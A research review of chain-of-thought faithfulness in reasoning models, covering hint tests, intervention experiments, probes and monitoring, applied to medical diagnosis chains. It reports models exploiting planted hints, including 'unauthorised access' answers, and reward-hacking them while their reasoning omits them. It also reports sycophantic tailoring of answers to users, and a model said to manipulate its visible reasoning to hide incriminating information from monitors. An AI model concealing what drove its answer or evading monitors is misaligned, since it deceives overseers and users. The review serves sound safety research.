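von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a larger experiment on nine open reasoning models. They took 600 math problems that every model had solved, stopped each model's reasoning at one of five points, changed it, and let the same model continue eight times. Some changes were harmful, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or were meant to be harmless, such as a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. They repeated the experiment with science and logic problems.

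The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest recovered more than 99% of the time, even after five successive wrong steps with some of their own reasoning between them.

To recover from a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote between 9% and 32% more than they originally had. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step, so the mistake can't be the reason. Every model wrote more after a paragraph from Wikipedia than after a wrong step, with increases of between 53% and 665%.

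Changes near the start reduced accuracy more than later ones, but Aravindan and Kejriwal cite research by Zhang and colleagues that found errors near the end did the most damage. Both findings are plausible, because an early error has more later steps to affect, while a late one leaves fewer steps in which to notice it. Models trained to reason at length may be better at using those steps to catch errors.

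Reasoning models are better at finding mistakes. On a test of locating the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning, GPT-4 scored 17% to 62% across five kinds of task, while o3 scored 64% to 92%. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B found 51% of the errors in word sorting, compared with 3% for the non-thinking version, but the two were about equal at arithmetic.

The experiment probably overstates how well these models recover in ordinary use. Every problem was one that the model could already solve, and a different model had written the wrong steps, which may have made them easier to spot than the model's own mistakes. Still, the results suggest that if only one call in a chain can use an expensive model, it should be a late call that includes the original problem. QwQ-32B, a strong model, succeeded on 97% of problems when it took over reasoning that the smallest model had begun, compared with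 99% when it continued its own. The smallest model succeeded on 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B, barely better than the 65% it managed with its own reasoning.

The most consistent loss of accuracy came from paraphrasing the reasoning, which was supposed to be harmless. Paraphrasing kept the content but removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of the models' sentences normally expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase, and several models then wrote much shorter reasoning and made more mistakes. A chain does something similar whenever one call turns tentative reasoning into a tidy summary for the next. Nobody has tested whether this makes the next call less likely to check what it receives, but a developer could reduce the risk by having each call pass on any uncertainty along with its conclusions.

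## Whether the reasoning mentions what moved the answer

A written diagnosis can seem complete and still omit what decided it. To detect such omissions, researchers add something to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the addition. Many published figures on faithfulness come from this method, called the hint test.

### The hint test step by step

The test has four steps:

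1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moved to the one the cue suggested.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Suppose a model reads the breathless woman's first message and answers "heart failure". A researcher adds one sentence, "My son is a nurse and thinks it's a clot", and the model now answers "clot in the lung". The case counts as an omission if the only evidence in the model's reasoning is the sudden onset, and as a mention if the reasoning includes the son's opinion as evidence for a clot. If the model still answers "heart failure", the researcher drops the case, because the remark didn't change the answer.

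The result is a rate:

mention rate = (answers that moved to the hint and whose reasoning mentions it) / (all answers that moved to the hint).

This rate does not measure how often hints influence a model. A model that followed only one hint in a thousand would still score 0% if its reasoning left that hint out.

### Switches that happen by chance

Models often answer the same question differently on a second try, so some answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic correct for this by looking at switches to options that nobody hinted at. Take questions with n options whose first answer was not the hinted one. Let p be the share of answers that move to the hinted option and q the share that move to some other option. If chance switches spread evenly, about q/(n − 2) of the answers reach the hinted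 option by chance. The fraction of hint-following answers that chance does not explain is then

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p),

and the corrected rate is the mention rate divided by α, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each (these numbers are invented). After the hint, 40 answers move to the hinted option, 16 move to one of the two other options, and 44 stay the same. The reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of the 40 cases, so the raw rate is 30%. Chance accounts for about 16/2 = 8 of the 40 switches, so α is 32/40 = 0.8 and the corrected rate is 30%/0.8 = 37.5%.

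METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the correction is too small when chance switches favour the hinted option. A model that has ruled out two of four options guesses between the remaining two, and one of those is usually right. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints, on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA set. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second prompt had hinted at the correct answer, a researcher could have counted those 16 as cases of the model following a hint without mentioning it.

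Wrong hints mostly avoid the problem. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, then suggests a wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to produce the suggested answer by chance.

### Six kinds of hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models existed. For example, they attributed an answer to an expert or arranged worked examples so that the positions of the correct options formed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this design compares similar prompts with and without the biasing feature, but does not change the reasoning to see what happens to the answer.

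The Anthropic team repeated the test on two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with six kinds of hint:

- **Sycophancy:** the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours one option.
- **Consistency:** the conversation contains an earlier answer that the model supposedly gave.
- **Visual pattern:** a mark appears next to the correct option in the worked examples, and next to the hinted option in the real question.
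- **Metadata:** tags around the question include an answer field.
- **Grader:** the prompt contains what looks like the code that will check the answer.
- **Unauthorised access:** the prompt says that the model has got into the system, gives the answer, and leaves it to the model whether to use it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%, averaged over all hint types. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Mentions also seemed rarer on harder questions.

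The team then trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also report more of it. The mention rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

In a further experiment, training rewarded the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings its reasoning mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk. After a hint pointing to "fish", the model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint, so a doctor who read the argument would not see what led to the answer.

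### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

All of these hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking models, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" is a more likely cause of the answers than the facts in the arguments.

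The worst model did this on 13% of question pairs, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on. These figures are not comparable with the 39% and 25% above, because Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all question pairs, whereas the hint test divides only by answers that a hint changed. A model can therefore do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

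Arcuschin and colleagues expect even low rates of unfaithful reasoning to matter in long interactions, or when software samples many answers and keeps the best one. A prompt chain is a small-scale example of a long interaction.

### Twelve open models and two ways of counting

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The answer changed to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Young did not correct for answers that switched by chance.

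Overall, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases, far more often than in the Anthropic experiment. DeepSeek R1, which was in both studies, mentioned it in 74.8% of cases here and 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests three causes for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the company hosting R1 may have updated it, and the judges of the reasoning used different criteria.

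The third cause may be large. Young counted mentions in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, software first searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. A separate keyword count compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. Six of the 12 models show how much the choice matters:

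| Model | Mentions, Claude as judge | Mentions, phrase search and panel | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
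| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young describes the ranking of the models as stable, but Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 by the phrase search and seventh by Claude's judgement. For hints about a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argues its way to B has mentioned the hint, but it is a matter of interpretation whether it has admitted relying on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model. A single percentage therefore means little without the study's definition of a mention.

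Claude judged that models mentioned hints involving unauthorised access (79.4%) and the grader (77.7%) most often, and hints involving their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%). The last figure matters for staged prompting because a revision call routinely includes the model's earlier answer.

Averaged over all 12 models, hint-related keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers (last two columns of the table). Young suggests that models suppress the admission, but the gap may also arise because final answers are normally short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a chain that passes on only each call's final answer will usually lose any mention of the hint in the reasoning.

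### Cues from users and cues from tools

In all these tests the cue was in the prompt, usually as part of what the user wrote. A chain also receives text from other sources, such as a patient record retrieved by software or the output of an earlier call. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source makes a difference.

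They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had to take a position, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained a clue to what the user would like to hear, for example that the user is conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call (a request the model makes to outside software). It was either a plain summary of the person's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

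The researchers used a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states that decision, then the share of all answers that follow it silently is

U = F(1 − V).

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those say so, then U is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

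All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference in V ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. U is the fairer comparison because OLMo rarely followed clues from tools, and the difference in U ranged from 3 to 21 points. Every model also stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, and this gap remained among clues that models had rated equally clear.

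Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap between tools and users. A prompt that told models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In several of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models silently adopted users' preferences more often. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

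This is the closest evidence on how text passed between calls might influence an answer, though Gema and colleagues tested opinions rather than diagnoses, and tool results rather than the output of an earlier call. If the same holds in medicine, a line in a retrieved note such as "previous doctor suspects heart failure" could affect the ranking but be mentioned less often in the reasoning than the same words from the patient. Stating such opinions plainly in the summary and labelling them as opinions might help, since models mentioned explicit clues more often than implicit ones.

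*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses software instead of instructions. A second model checks whether the explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, the software removes the hint and resubmits the question, so an uncredited hint can't influence the final answer. The paper proves that this brings the mention rate to 100%, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the checker makes no mistakes. However, the system would also remove correct hints, such as the opinion of a son who was right.

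### Influences that need written work

A model can copy "the answer is B" from a prompt without writing out any reasoning. METR argues that this is why models don't mention such hints, and that the test is weak evidence about influences that take substantial reasoning to act on. On this view, a model uses its written reasoning as a scratchpad when it needs one. Anthropic had noted the same limitation in its own study.

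To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and the open model Qwen3 235B math problems that the models could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess. Some clues stated the answer. Others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. METR measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything first.

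METR looked at 21,272 runs in which the model could not use the clue without written reasoning. Only three had reasoning that plausibly left out both the clue and the steps for working it out, and METR isn't certain about those.

This result depends on a generous definition. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in deciphering it. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that says a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, would count as faithful, even though a reader couldn't tell that the calculation came from the clue. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

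METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for clues that the models could use without writing anything, it caught about 99%. But if only 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, o3 would correctly flag about 99 runs and wrongly flag about 376.

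Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with Gemini models. They distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. The models often followed simple hints that their reasoning didn't mention. Complex hints barely raised the rate at which the models chose the hinted answer compared with no hint, and when the models did follow one, they worked it out in their written reasoning.

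Dhoot and Hao (2026) repeated that experiment on 11 newer models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. One of their complex hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted option is C. With simple hints, the models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer when given no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points.

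Low rates for complex hints don't prove that models can't use them silently. Dhoot and Hao note that a model might not follow a hint that takes effort, even if it could. What counts as complex also varies by model. Most of the 11 needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models do more calculation without writing it down, fewer influences will have to appear in the text.

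The two sides have mostly tested different things. The low mention rates come from cues that a model can use without intermediate steps, while the reassuring results come from cues that require several. Gema and colleagues show how much these cases differ. Their monitor had to detect whether a model had tailored an opinion to a preference, which a model can do without calculation. The monitor scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the clue came from a tool, letting the monitor read the reasoning made no detectable difference.

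Many of the influences that matter in diagnosis are probably simple. A model can favour the diagnosis that a relative suggested, or the one whose symptoms came first, without writing out any steps. The METR result is more relevant to a long inference, such as linking a rare drug effect to a symptom through a second condition.

### What a missing mention proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) makes a different argument against the hint test. A written account of a large parallel calculation has to leave things out, and it can be incomplete without being false. On questions that required several steps, many of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. A larger budget for generating answers raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings, which suggests that tight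 token limits caused some of the omissions. That explanation fits poorly with the Anthropic result, where reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint can also nudge what a model writes in its reasoning, and that the model leaves the hint out because mentioning it wouldn't help it reach the answer. In the breathless woman's case, her son's remark might lead the model to look harder for signs of a clot and notice the sudden onset. The onset would then be part of what caused the answer, and the reasoning would be incomplete rather than a post hoc rationalisation. To tell the two apart, researchers have to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

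The omission can matter to a doctor either way. A model's reason for suspecting a clot is stronger evidence if the model found it independently than if it found it because someone had already suggested a clot, and the text looks the same in both cases.

### Removing findings from a diagnosis

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) took the opposite approach in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, removing findings from patient cases to see which ones affected a model's choice. They tested five small open models, four of them trained for medicine. For each of the 500 structured cases in the main data set, they selected eight findings and tried every combination.

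Their measure is the model's preference for a diagnosis d over its closest rival when it can see only the findings in a set T:

v(T) = s(d) − max s(other diagnoses),

where s is the log probability that the model gives to each option's letter. To see whether two findings a and b have a joint effect beyond their separate ones, they calculate

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither).

Suppose the preference for a clot is 0 with no findings, 1 with the operation alone, 1 with the swollen calf alone, and 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the two findings together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as a doctor would expect. The same method extends to three or more findings.

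Five medically trained reviewers examined 130 of the strong interactions and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid ones involved absent findings. For instance, "no recent travel" increased the models' support for an asthma attack and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The sample deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how common such errors are. Still, chains whose summaries list absent findings carry a risk, because a model may treat a finding that helps to rule out some diseases as support for an unrelated one.

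In another example, the case notes said that a relative had myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Family history is legitimate evidence, but the models seemed to give great weight to the name of the disease. Without that line, one model favored myasthenia gravis much less, though it still ranked it first, and another switched to a different diagnosis.

Liao and colleagues told the models to return only an option letter, so there was no written reasoning to compare with these effects. A developer could add that comparison to a chain by deleting one finding at a time, rerunning the differential call, and checking whether the findings that change the ranking are the ones listed as evidence. A finding that changes the ranking but isn't listed would be the same kind of omission that the hint test detects, and the developer wouldn't need to plant a hint to find it.

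### What system cards report about current models

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing how it had tested a new model, for Claude Opus 4. According to the card, the model used planted clues much less often than earlier ones, which made the hint test less informative. By September 2025, Anthropic stated in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test dedicated to faithfulness. The hint test still works, however. All 11 models in Dhoot and Hao's experiment, including the later Claude Opus 4.8, followed simple hints more often than chance would explain.

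More recent cards focus more on whether a monitor can catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning. The news outlet Transformer reported in 2026 that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than previous models and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. This doesn't show how often Astra does so in ordinary use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its sibling model Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring wherever outside users run Astra with tools.

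Omissions can also do harm in a diagnostic chain when there is no hint, bias or misbehaviour. If a model call can't open the file of blood results and writes a differential diagnosis anyway without mentioning the failure, the next call can't distinguish normal results from unread ones. A developer can reduce the risk by giving every call a required field for anything it tried and failed to do, and by having the software record failed file requests itself in case the model omits them.

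## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model can write a sound argument that a patient has a clot in the lung and still have chosen that diagnosis for some other reason. Researchers test for this by changing the argument and checking whether the answer changes. These intervention tests don't require a planted hint, but their results are easy to misread because an answer can stay the same for several reasons.

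### Two routes from question to answer

A question can influence a model's answer along two routes:

question → written reasoning → answer

question → answer

The direct route is normally open, because the question is still in the context when the model writes its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives two conditions for the answer to come through the written reasoning. The reasoning must be necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. It must also be sufficient, meaning that a reader who saw the reasoning but not the question could predict the model's answer. In symbols, sufficiency means that the entropy H(A | C) is low, where C is the reasoning and A is the answer.

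Written steps can be sufficient for a reader to predict the model's answer without being necessary for the model to reach it, and vice versa. A reader can predict the answer from a paragraph that ends "so this is probably a clot", but the model might have said "clot" without writing that paragraph. A model may also have to write down that one calf is swollen before it can reach the right diagnosis, although that sentence alone wouldn't be enough for a reader to tell which diagnosis it chose.

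Reasoning that is both necessary and sufficient can still leave out something that influenced the answer. If the son's remark affects the answer only by leading the model to write about the breathless woman's swollen calf, the written reasoning has both properties but never mentions the son. The paper's third property, completeness, requires that the prompt P add almost no information about the answer A once the reasoning C is known, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. This reasoning meets that requirement too, because the remark affects the answer only through what the model wrote.

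### How much of a hint travels through the text

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measured the two routes separately for hints that the reasoning did not mention. Let x be the question and x_h the same question with a hint, and let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then for each question

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

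indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning gives the direct effect, and using the new reasoning without the hint gives the indirect effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of "clot" is 0.30 with neither the son's remark nor the reasoning it prompted, 0.40 with only the remark, and 0.65 with only that reasoning. The remark's direct effect is 0.10 and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.35, so most of its influence comes through reasoning that never mentions the remark.

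The main experiment tested three small models on three sets of questions. In every combination, a hint attributed to a Stanford professor had a clear indirect effect on the answer, through the written reasoning. Tags that stated the answer outright mostly influenced the answer directly, while marks next to the hinted option mostly influenced it through the reasoning. Reasoning that omits a hint is therefore not always a post hoc rationalisation. However, the model that sorted the texts found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found, so some texts classed as omitting the hint did mention it.

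### The four tests of 2023

Most current intervention tests derive from an Anthropic experiment reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning texts per question, averaging four sentences each. They then altered the texts in four ways.

In a test called early answering, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model already gave its final answer after the first of five sentences, the answer didn't depend on the other four.

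In the second test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model correctly multiplied the two and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

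They scored both tests by the area over a curve, which is roughly the average share of altered texts that led to a different answer:

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Many academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
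| School science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning far more in algebra than in school science. Reasoning also often changed its answers to logic questions, but barely made them more accurate.

The other two tests checked whether the model used the text in hidden ways. Rewording the text made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the exact wording didn't carry a code only the model could read. Filler dots didn't improve answers as the sentences did, so the model seemed to need more than extra computation. However, some newer models do gain from filler, and several that von Recum and colleagues tested did worse after a paraphrase.

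A changed answer is fairly good evidence that the model used the text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the mistake, noticed and repaired it, or had enough other support for its conclusion. Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent view of how the model reached its answers, so they could not check any of the tests against the model's actual reasoning.

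On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without reasoning first.

### Erasing a step from the model itself

Removing a sentence such as "blood clots often follow operations" from a model's reasoning doesn't stop the model from using that fact, because the fact is also stored in its weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the model itself. For each sentence of reasoning, they trained a copy of the model to assign lower probability to the sentence's content words. That copy then answered the original question without writing any reasoning.

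The method only makes sense if the training removes little else. After training, the models gave the same answers as before to an average of at least 94.8% of other questions from the same set, and their MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.3 points.

Across four small models and four sets of questions, erasing at least one step changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of questions. Erasing a step changed answers more often than adding a mistake to the text in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For LLaMA-3-8B on difficult school science questions, erasure changed 40% of answers and an added mistake changed 16%. Tutek and colleagues regard the erasure figures as a lower bound, because an answer can stay the same if the erasure fails or if the model has another way to reach it.

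However, the test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. It shows that the text matches knowledge the model relies on, which is a kind of faithfulness, but not that the model needed to write the text. The difference matters if a doctor wants to correct a differential diagnosis and have the final answer change, because a model can describe its knowledge accurately and still give the same answer after the correction.

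### Harder tasks make the text matter more

The contrast between algebra and school science suggests that models use their written reasoning when they can't manage without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a study from September 2026, tested this idea on a larger scale. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They counted how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer:

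| Questions | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B | Wrong after the edit: Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the edits did more damage on the sets where the models were less accurate. The third model, which learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, was much more resistant to the edits, and its results did not follow this pattern.

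The researchers altered numbers in the GSM8K problems but mostly inserted false statements elsewhere, so the kind of edit could have explained the difference. To check, they tested the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements in GSM8K reasoning led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format and the kind of edit stayed the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

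The pattern looks real, but the rates probably overstate how much the models relied on their own reasoning. On a hard question, some continuations would go wrong without any edit. Some inserted sentences also confidently stated a wrong answer, which may have worked as a hint when the model could not reliably recall a fact. Two people who labelled a sample of continuations found a rate of 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the study's automatic labels. The 24% figure was still higher than the rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

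The study also shows how hard it is to distinguish ignoring an error from repairing it. Another model read the continuations that reached the right answer and judged which of the two had happened. It classified between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring the error, depending on how its instructions were worded. Any estimate of how often a model ignores its reasoning depends heavily on how "ignoring" is defined.

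These results fit the METR and Google DeepMind findings on complex hints, which models could use only after writing out the work. They suggest that in diagnosis, the written steps matter least in routine cases that a model could answer immediately, and more in cases near the limit of its ability.

### Whether later steps matter less

In the same study, an edit a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. Part of this decline occurs because a late edit leaves fewer steps for the error to affect.

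Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of each step on the model's confidence. They altered a step, deleted the rest and compared the model's margin before and after. The margin m is the lead of the correct answer over its strongest rival, on a scale that allows comparison between models. Their score is

100 × (m_clean − m_altered) / |m_clean|.

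If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. If it rises from 8 to 12, the score is −50, so the model became more confident after someone damaged its reasoning.

They tested three models with between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of bracket matching, math word problems and logic puzzles about invented creatures. On the math problems, the average scores were 96.7 for Llama, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5 for Gemma. On the logic puzzles, Gemma got 99% right, but its score was −52.5. Its written steps seem to have interfered with answers it could reach without them.

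Ye and colleagues report that a step's effect peaks 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and then decays, but their own results are more varied. On the math problems, the effect peaked at step 5 or 6 of 8. On the logic puzzles, it peaked at the last step for two of the three models, which leaves no room for decay. Because they deleted everything after the altered step, a low score for a late step may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough. Some evidence suggests that late steps often matter less, but it doesn't identify a fixed point after which a reader can disregard them.

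### Writing on after the answer is settled

Another approach is to read the answer from the model's internal values while it is still writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, by training a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from those values. They also interrupted the reasoning and forced an answer, and they asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had indicated a final answer.

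On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could find a conclusion in the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose as the text grew. For R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its text lagged behind its internal state even on the harder questions.

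On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured one answer until step 38, where R1 mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. The text and the probe's prediction then changed at about the same time.

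Expressions of doubt partly reflected real uncertainty. In R1's MMLU responses, steps in which it reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation were about half as common when the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). But these steps did not reliably occur close to a change in the probe's prediction.

Much of the later text was also unnecessary for accuracy. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tried a similar method, stopping once further reasoning no longer changes the answer. This saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy.

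These experiments do not show that the extra text is false. A doctor who recognises a disease at once may still go through the alternatives, and that check is worthwhile even if it rarely changes the diagnosis. The text misleads readers when it looks like an open search but the model's answer is already fixed. For example, R1 went over the options three times, and a doctor who read this as uncertainty would have been wrong.

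### Steps that look important

A person who checks a model's reasoning will naturally concentrate on the steps that seem to matter most. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals which steps those are. At every step, they had the model finish its reasoning 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

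A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the probability given the text s so far, and Q is the probability once step a has been added. They call a step consequential if it clearly changes the probability by more than 0.1.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two sentences look equally useful, the first changed nothing, while the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

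Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on math problems with its thinking mode off and even less with it on. Du and colleagues asked other models to find them, and the best one fell short by far more than measurement noise would explain. Models they trained for this task did better, but mainly on failed solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, compared with 8–16% when it was right.

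Those readers were language models, but Tutek and colleagues asked people how strongly each step supported the answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much erasing the step changed the model's answer.

A step can have low importance in this sense and still be useful. If a model would work out the same intermediate result on every attempt, writing it down does not change the probability of any answer, even though the answer may depend on that result. The measure detects only steps that shift these probabilities, so it may find none in a reliable calculation.

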